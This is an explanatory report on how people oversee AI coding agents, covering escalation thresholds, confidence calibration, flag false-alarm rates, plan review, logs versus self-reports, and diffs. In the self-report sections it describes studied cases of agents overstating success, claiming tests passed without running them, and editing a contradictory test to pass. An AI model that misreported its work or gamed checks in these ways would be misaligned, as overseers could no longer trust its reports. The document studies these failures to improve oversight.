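Certain kinds of action trigger an approval prompt whether or not the agent is unsure. An agent can also involve a person when it is unsure, by asking a question before acting, stopping partway to escalate, or marking the doubtful parts of its finished work. These behaviors affect detection latency differently.

An agent implementing the gym's refund rule may not know whether refunds reduce what a member owes. If it asks before writing the function, the answer prevents the error. If it guesses wrong and marks the line as doubtful, the error lasts until someone reads the mark, but that person knows where to look. If it guesses wrong and later finds old invoices that contradict the guess, it can stop and report the conflict, so someone learns about the error during the run, before other work depends on it.

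### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when the chance of an error, multiplied by the extra time needed to fix it if it is found late, exceeds the time the interruption takes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood the refund rule, finding the mistake late would add 600 minutes of work, and answering the question takes 5 minutes. Going ahead without asking would add 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes on average, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. With these times, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.8%.

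In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove an equivalent rule. If an agent's confidence is accurate, it minimizes expected loss by escalating whenever that confidence falls below 1 minus the loss from escalating divided by the loss from an error. In the refund example the threshold is 99.2%, so an agent that is 98% sure should still ask. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss. An agent that is 99.5% confident when it should be 98% confident will not ask, and each such decision wastes an average of 7 minutes.

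The rule assumes the person gives the right answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the helper's reliability to the calculation. If the person is right only 95% of the time and the agent follows their answer, asking takes 5 + 0.05 × 600 = 35 minutes on average, nearly three times as long as going ahead. The person would have to be right more than about 98.8% of the time for asking to save time, so it matters whether the question reaches someone who knows the refund policy.

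The rule also treats every interruption as equally disruptive and every answer as equally careful. An agent that faced 100 decisions like this one would ask 100 questions, and the person might answer the last ones as carelessly as people answer a long series of approval prompts.

### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong actions, which is 16, and 10% of the 980 sound ones, which is 98. A reviewer sees 114 flags, and only 14% of them point to an error. This is a base-rate problem, because sound actions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching all 20 errors would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 25%.

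Flags like these are still worth checking. At five minutes each, the 114 flags take 9.5 hours to check and reveal 16 of the 20 errors, while checking all 1,000 actions would take 83 hours and reveal four more. But people may stop taking the flags seriously after many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If reviewers checked only one flag in seven, they would find about two of the errors.

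Some developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) worried that false positives from an AI reviewer would reduce their trust in it and distract them from real issues. These interviews did not measure how many warnings the developers would ignore.

### Do agents know when they are wrong?

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it succeeds in 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Calibration alone doesn't make flags useful. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its tasks and states 30% confidence for every one is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. To be useful for this, its confidence must also be lower when it fails than when it succeeds. Researchers measure this ability, called *discrimination*, as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence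 than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on 100 programming tasks that required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success twice, once from the task description and existing code, and once after reading the finished change.

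| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted success after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Kaddour and colleagues note that Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model they tested in 2025.

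Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures. It may have made them slightly worse at it, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent gave an 82% chance after reading a solution that was plausible but wrong.

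Estimates made during the run were no better. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of GPT runs and 97% of Claude runs, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A rule that escalated whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds of run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that early signs of uncertainty do not predict failure when agents do long research tasks. It notes that these agents often abandon one line of search for another, so doubt about an early step may be a poor guide to whether the final answer is right.

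Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on simulated tasks, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its estimates can therefore help a team decide which work needs a reviewer, but they don't show the reviewer where the mistake is.

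### How confidence affects the amount of review

Better discrimination can save people a lot of checking. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a confidence level with each answer. For each system, the researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence cutoff below which a person would review the answer, then tested the cutoff on the other half. They simulated the human review by assuming that 90% of reviewed answers would end up correct.

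GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of its answers reviewed, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated, so a team can't use a benchmark score to estimate how much review a system will need.

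The share of answers that need review depends partly on how finely a system expresses its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no cutoff short of reviewing every answer met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination, but 61.9% of its answers needed review because the nearest available cutoff raised reliability to 87%, well past the target.

According to Chatrath and colleagues, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if only 68% of reviewed answers ended up correct, while GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. A system that struggles to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones sends more work to people, so its results depend more on the reviewers being right.

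### Whether agents ask when something is missing

Even an agent that knows its chance of being right may not escalate at the right point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with a prediction and a statistic showing how accurate it was likely to be in that kind of case. They asked the models whether to act on the prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Neither model size nor model family explained the differences. When acting wrongly was four times as bad as escalating, the right choice was to escalate if the accuracy was below 75%.

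Telling GPT-5-mini about these costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained another model to calculate the expected cost step by step, and it decided correctly almost every time. When they removed the accuracy statistic, it decided correctly about 84% of the time. The model had learned to apply the asking rule but still had trouble estimating its own chance of being right.

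In practice, nobody gives the agent that statistic, and the agent must also notice that something is missing. Several benchmarks test this by removing information from a task. *ClarEval* (2026) turned 750 programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous versions. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most such tests involve a single function or a repair to existing code. It instead tests agents that build a whole project, where a missing requirement can affect the entire design.

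*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 database and software tasks. Each task has three to five missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions, which the agent can resolve only by asking a simulated colleague. The table shows how often agents solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
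|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The benchmark is deliberately strict, since an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four only about 14% of the time. Ordinary tasks may have fewer gaps, and a sensible guess will sometimes be right. The share of gaps that agents asked about is therefore more informative than the share of tasks they solved. In software tasks, no model asked about even half of the gaps, and GPT-5.4 usually started work without noticing them.

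Asking all the questions at the start would leave many gaps unnoticed. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps became apparent only once the agent could look around.

### Questions that come too late

An agent that is slow to notice missing information may get it too late for it to help much. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points in the run, so the results do not depend on how well agents ask questions. The table shows the share of short tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing information was about either the goal or the data to use.

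| When the agent received the information | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. Agents that learned about the data source very late did worse than agents that never learned about it, perhaps because the former disrupted work that might otherwise have passed. Each column covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The pattern also varies with the kind of information. In code-repair tasks with a missing rule or limit, agents still did better with a late answer (68%) than with none (56%).

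On their own, agents asked questions too late or not at all. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

These results seem to conflict with those of Trinh and colleagues, since agents need to explore before they can find the gaps but need answers before they have done much work. A short reading phase would reconcile the two. The agent would read the existing code or data without changing anything, ask its questions together, and only then start to build.

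### Who stops whom in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The paper divides sessions into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. Claude's rate rose faster with difficulty than the rate of interruptions did.

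New users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder tasks, which need more human input.

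Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%), which had little to do with doubt about the instructions. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, with questions that might reveal a misunderstanding. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which suggests that Claude had often gone ahead without information it needed.

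The study counts how often Claude stopped but doesn't measure how many errors this prevented. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, that it may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping. The increase in stops on harder tasks fits Hathidara's finding that an agent can learn to recognize hard tasks, but it does not show that Claude can identify which of its decisions are wrong.

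### Highlighting doubtful code

After finishing its work, an agent can mark the parts it doubts. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review for LLM-Generated Multi-File Changes* (2026) observes that models convey the same confidence in risky code as in safe code, so these marks could help reviewers.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting with 30 programmers, who each corrected three pieces of faulty AI-written code. One piece had no highlights. Another had highlights on the words and symbols the model had been least likely to produce, and the third had them on the parts programmers were most likely to change.

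Highlighting code that the model was unlikely to generate did not help programmers. A function can have many good names, so the model may give each one a low probability even though none is wrong. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to change worked better. With these highlights, they finished in 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 minutes with the probability highlights and 9.3 with none. Their code also passed 50% of tests, compared with 38% without highlights, but this difference could be due to chance.

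Those highlights were unusually good because the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. An agent working on new code has no such corrections to use.

Highlights can also draw attention away from the rest of the code. Programmers changed about 13% of the unhighlighted code when the highlights showed likely changes, compared with 21% of the code when there were no highlights. This often saved unnecessary work, but in one task the only highlight marked an extra zero. Removing the zero made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in a rare case that the tests did not cover, and a reviewer who looked only at the highlight would have missed that error.

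A larger, more recent experiment, using medical questions instead of code, found no improvement in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people AI answers, half of them wrong, with the AI's uncertainty displayed in different ways. People were right about 66% of the time without a display and between 62% and 65% of the time with one. Highlighting uncertain words raised their rate of agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step reduced the share of answers for which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display to judge the answer instead of checking it elsewhere. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting* warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with intended users.

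### Errors made with confidence

The main objection to all these methods is that an agent does not flag errors in work it has no doubt about. Flags may therefore catch the errors that reviewers would have noticed anyway. In the earlier example, half of all errors were easy to see, half were very hard, and the average time to notice an error was 25.5 days. If flags exposed every easy error immediately and none of the hard ones, that average would fall only to about 24.8 days.

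Confident errors are common. The results of Chatrath and colleagues imply that, with the chosen cutoffs, about 133 of every 1,000 answers from GPT-5.4 and 114 of every 1,000 from Sonnet 5 would be wrong and go through without review.

One response is to ask for faults instead of confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, it gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed tasks, down from 72%. In one case, the agent gave a change an 85% chance in an ordinary review because the change added a missing field in the expected place. When told to look for bugs, the agent noticed that a later function would leave the field out and gave the change a 25% chance.

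This review cost about twice as much, and some of the improvement came from lowering every estimate. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for right and wrong solutions, and a simple statistical correction could have done the same without a second review. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for wrong solutions, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

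Asking several models whether a task will succeed may not help either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction in 87% of cases, and they were right in only 13% of those.

Developers can also train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues did this with a mid-sized model, which solved more tasks as a result. The improvement carried over between database and software tasks, which suggests that the model learned a general ability to notice gaps.

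A third possibility is to require the agent, even when it has no doubts, to list every rule it applied that its instructions did not state, at least where money is involved. An agent that was certain about refunds would still have to write "refunds treated like cancellations", and someone at the gym could spot the mistake in seconds. The list would omit any rule that the agent wrongly believed was in its instructions. Someone also needs time to read the list and respond, since Wang and colleagues found that doubts voiced by agents can go unanswered.

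## Plans, logs and the agent's own report

A reviewer has to divide their attention between the list of assumptions and everything else a run produces. To find out what happened, they can read the plan the agent wrote beforehand, the log of its tool calls, or the self-report it wrote at the end. These records differ in author and length, and each can show errors that the others don't.

| Record | Who writes it | Median length | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to hide |
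|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before it acts | 6 steps | A misunderstood task or an unwanted approach | Anything that goes wrong during the work |
| Log | The surrounding software, during the run | 59 tool calls | A skipped check, an ignored error message or an unauthorized action | A wrong rule inside an ordinary edit |
| Self-report | The agent, at the end | 4 claims | A shortcut the agent admits, or a claim that contradicts the log | Anything the agent left out or did not notice |

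The lengths come from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which compares the three records in coding work. For the gym's billing function, neither the plan nor the log would look wrong. The agent might falsely state in its self-report that the function subtracts refunds, but a reader would have to check the code to discover the error.

### How much of a run the report covers

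Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, that developers had recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. A language model split each self-report into separate claims. Simple rules, with a model's help in harder cases, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. The share of actions that no claim matched, called *omission*, averaged 0.906, so self-reports referred to about one action in eleven.

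Much of that figure results from the measure, which counts each claim as covering at most one action. "I updated all 12 files" counts as covering one. If a report makes four claims about 59 actions, its omission is at least 55/59, or 0.93, even if every claim is accurate and well chosen. The study also compared the last message of each session with all of the session's actions, although a session can include several requests with a report after each.

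The rate of omission in agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A short report is normal and is only weak evidence of faulty work.

The study's other main finding is that reports drift toward the plan when the agent departs from it. The researchers measured this by reducing each record to a sequence of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so its divergence from the plan is 1/3. If the agent then reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan, but only two-thirds of it matches the log. The drift index is the report's match with the plan minus its match with the log, which here is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive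 index means the report matches the plan better than it matches the work.

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports generally did not match the plan better than the log. But the index rose as execution departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of this correlation may come from how the study classified actions. It sorted plans and reports by wording but tool calls by tool name and command, so a plan and a report that use the same loose wording can match each other but not the log.

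Departing from the plan is not in itself a sign of bad work. Agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed further from its plan. There is still good reason to read the log when it doesn't match the plan, because that is where the agent's own report is least likely to describe what happened.

### What a report must not leave out

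An agent's report has to leave things out, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. An omission is a defect only if the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to rank facts about a run. It ranks highest the facts whose absence could change a user's instructions or judgment, such as failures, assumptions and remaining risks.

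Researchers recorded agents doing 37 repair tasks in Python projects, turned facts from the records into 4,799 questions, and had a model answer them from different material.

| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them. People could therefore get the information by asking, but they rarely ask about a problem they have not heard of. In one run, an agent working on Django, a web framework, found that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its progress reports did not convey this risk.

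Much of the missing information was relevant to supervising the work. On 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision, answers were 55% accurate when based on the reports and 91% accurate when based on the full record. This gap was nearly as large as the gap for all the questions.

A brief mention is often not enough. Human annotators estimated that more than half of the gap concerned things that the reports had mentioned in too little detail. Adding specific evidence from the record raised the score by 19 points compared with adding another bare mention, which made no detectable difference. The 19-point gain is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the evidence. Reports can also improve without getting longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, accuracy rose by about eight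 points.

Models wrote and answered the questions, so reports may score higher for including exact details, such as file names, that a person would not need. The scores still support including these items in every report: checks that failed or did not run, requirements the agent did not meet, departures from its instructions, changes outside the project, and assumptions it could not confirm. Each needs enough detail to act on. For example, "no test includes a refund" is much more useful than "some cases untested".

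When a free-form report mentions no problems, there may have been none, or the agent may have left them out. A fixed heading such as "Checks not run" removes some of this ambiguity because the agent has to name a check or write "none", and someone can compare that answer with the log.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

An agent's report can also contain false claims. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for points where a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. Of the 16,118 they found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was false.

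Breakdowns became less frequent over time, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. This increase is uncertain because it was not statistically significant in either group when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of command-line breakdowns and 20.4% of editor breakdowns, so the growing share of command-line sessions may explain part of the increase. Because breakdowns became less frequent overall, inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent even though their share grew.

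The study counts only breakdowns that developers objected to in the conversation, so it misses false reports that developers believed and any errors those reports hid. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by sampling 435 reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared each claim with the record of the work before it, and 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. The 37.24% is a share of reports, while the 22.58% is a share of breakdowns, so the two are not comparable.

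Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Most of the agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different repository from the one the pull request used. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version.

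Agents make other claims without running any check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. Software could flag that claim without understanding the code, because the log contains no test run.

For harder cases, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record. They tested it on 2,356 claims. Their published rates imply that about 484 were unfaithful and that the detector flagged 462, about 420 of them correctly. A person who checked only the flagged claims would examine a fifth of all claims and find 87% of the unfaithful ones. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. The detector can run before anyone reads the report, so it could shorten the delay to minutes. But it can't flag a problem that the report never touches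 on, and the researchers warn that their labels may share some of its errors.

A checker needs the report as well as the log. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model attempted programming tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the others. In 12 of the runs, the instructions did not forbid editing tests. Judged by the log alone, nine of those runs ended in a false claim of success, but in all nine the model had edited the contradictory test and disclosed this in its report.

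### What people find in a trace

Most people see a *trace* rather than a raw log. A trace combines the agent's actions with its own descriptions of them, often alongside screenshots, so it is partly self-report. In the first of three 12-person studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked a web agent to add side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

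The second study tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable and still contain a mistake, such as when an agent visits the right website but misreads a price.

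For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, four with this display and four with an ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
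| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, though with so few people the size of that effect is very uncertain.

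One possible cause is the green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete. The researchers added these marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a check mark even if the agent had not met it. A display like this might work better if the marks came from an independent check.

### Reviewing the plan before the work starts

Of the three records, only the plan lets a person correct a mistake before the agent acts on it. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see, but people only glance at some plans. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

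Waypoint is a tool that makes an agent's plans easier to question. The agent must list its assumptions and label each one by its support: evidence in the code, a claim from an outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. It must also list its main decisions, the alternatives it rejected, and the checks that will show whether each phase is complete. Before a person sees the plan, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions. The developer can then comment on any line, reject an assumption or add a check. At the gym, a developer who read "refunds count as cancellations (no evidence found)" could reject the assumption and prevent the billing error before the agent wrote any code.

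Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review one plan with Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests, completion checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
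| Corrections or additions to required behavior | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The developers asked for more practices that expose errors, and the agents followed those requests more often. In the ordinary mode, most of the requests that agents ignored were about testing, final verification or delivering the work in small steps. Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence for each check while it works, and this instruction may have contributed as much to the improvement as the review did.

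The study does not show that reviewing plans leads to fewer mistakes. All 32 results passed every test of the required behavior, but so did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. The tests were also incomplete, since one agent passed them despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. After using Waypoint, developers were more willing to let the agent proceed but scored no better on questions about the code and the plan. The new trace display also raised confidence more clearly than understanding.

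The extra ten minutes, including the agent's time revising the plan, could still be worthwhile. In the earlier refund example, a misunderstanding found late would add 600 minutes of work, so the longer review recovers the extra time on average if it lowers the chance of such a misunderstanding by about 1.6 percentage points. That reduction is plausible for a large change to the billing system but not for a small fix.

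### Training agents to admit failures

Better displays can't reveal what an agent left out of its report, so some researchers try to change what agents write. Ordinary training may encourage overstatement, because a model that is rewarded when a judge believes the task is complete can get that reward by confidently claiming success, even if it failed. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the output of tools, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions were no more accurate.

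OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. After finishing a task, the model writes a second message, called a confession. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and leaves the reward for the task unchanged. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets a model collect a reward for turning itself in and keep what it gained from misbehaving.

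If confessing a shortcut cost the model its task reward, the model would have a reason to hide it. With separate rewards, the model gains nothing by hiding it. The method does not directly discourage the shortcut, so its main benefit is earlier discovery, not fewer errors. The training also needs a way to tell honest confessions from false ones. The OpenAI researchers argue that the confession reward is harder to exploit than the task reward, but they present this as a hypothesis.

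In a later replication on a much smaller model, the blogger abhishuoza found that training made confessions more honest. They stayed honest when instructions pressured the model to conceal its behavior, except under an explicit jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's training. But honesty depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. This limits the method in cases like the gym's, because an agent that sincerely misunderstood refunds doesn't know it has anything to confess, unlike an agent that edited a test to make it pass.

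Rewarding a model only for avoiding false claims could make its reports worse, because the safest report would be a vague one. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places but had missed one, a button on a chart. Deleting the whole claim would also remove useful information, so a good correction keeps the six places where the agent did the work and flags the button. Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring reports separately from the work and testing whether the score distinguishes accurate reports from merely cautious ones.

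### Linking claims to evidence

A report can also make its claims easier to check by linking each one to a log entry, file or test result. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that builds these links automatically:

1. Software copies the transcript of the session without changing it.
2. It pairs each command with its output.
3. A model groups these pairs into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result, and adds labeled links between them. A link might show that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim.
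4. A reader starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original records.

The model's links are interpretations and can be wrong, so the system keeps the transcript. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on a data analysis and a coding task, but these examples do not measure whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

Links can reduce the amount of reading. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. Their system picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters applied. If an agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake on the page and correct it there. Fourteen participants worked faster with the system and reported less effort, but that comparison covers only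 the tasks they completed correctly. The system also missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, so a reader who sees only its selection may not see a page that contradicts the answer.

These results suggest that linked evidence saves time, but they show little sign so far that it helps people find more errors. The improved trace display also had links, and its users accepted just as many wrong answers. In the earlier study of summaries, some participants trusted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence. Readers still have to judge whether the linked evidence supports the claim.

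More precise claims would make that easier. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent state what it checked, under which conditions, and what remains unverified. One agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the program it was supposed to run in, and told the user that it should start normally. It froze when the user next tried it. In the researchers' suggested version, the agent reports the successful test and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". Nobody has tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

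The evidence also must not depend on the agent's own misunderstanding. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. An agent that treats refunds like cancellations might write a test in which a member pays $60, gets $60 back and still has a total of $60. The test would pass, and the report could link to it as proof that refunds work. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to open the test and notice that the expected total should be zero.

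## Reviewing changes: diffs, size and pace

A reviewer would find that test in the diff, among all the other lines the agent changed. Software produces the diff by comparing the files before and after, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. But a reviewer can still miss a mistake if the diff doesn't show it or if they read too much too quickly.

### What a diff leaves out

In a diff, a plus sign marks each added line and a minus sign marks each removed one. The core of the gym's faulty billing function might look like this:

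```diff
+ for entry in entries:
+     if entry.type in ("cancelled", "refund"):
+         continue
+     total = total + entry.amount
```

The third line makes the program skip an entry, so the function skips refunds as well as cancelled charges. The diff doesn't show that a subtraction is missing, so a reviewer will notice only if they know the refund rule and look for the line that should apply it. The diff also can't show whether the request was wrong. If the gym's manager had mistakenly asked the agent to ignore refunds, this code would match the request exactly.

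A diff also leaves out most of the code that a change affects. Suppose the gym's revenue forecast subtracts refunds from the billing total. Once someone corrects the billing function to subtract refunds, the forecast will subtract them twice, but its file won't appear in the diff because nobody edited it.

Reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analyzed 92,042 comments that people had left on specific lines in agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the program used to find these references missed many of them. In one case, an agent had edited instructions for using a function, and the reviewer pointed out that a different version of the function was more common. The odds of such a comment were about 35% higher for every tenfold increase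 in the number of code files.

### How fast people can review code

Reviewers can deliberately search for omissions. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes formal inspections at IBM that used checklists with separate questions about missing logic. One question was "If a keyword has many unique values, are they all checked?" A reviewer who asked it could have found the refund mistake.

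A typical inspection team had four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each person first studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. They then met, and one paraphrased the program aloud while the others looked for errors, at about 150 lines an hour. Meetings lasted no more than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The team recorded errors but left fixing them for later. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

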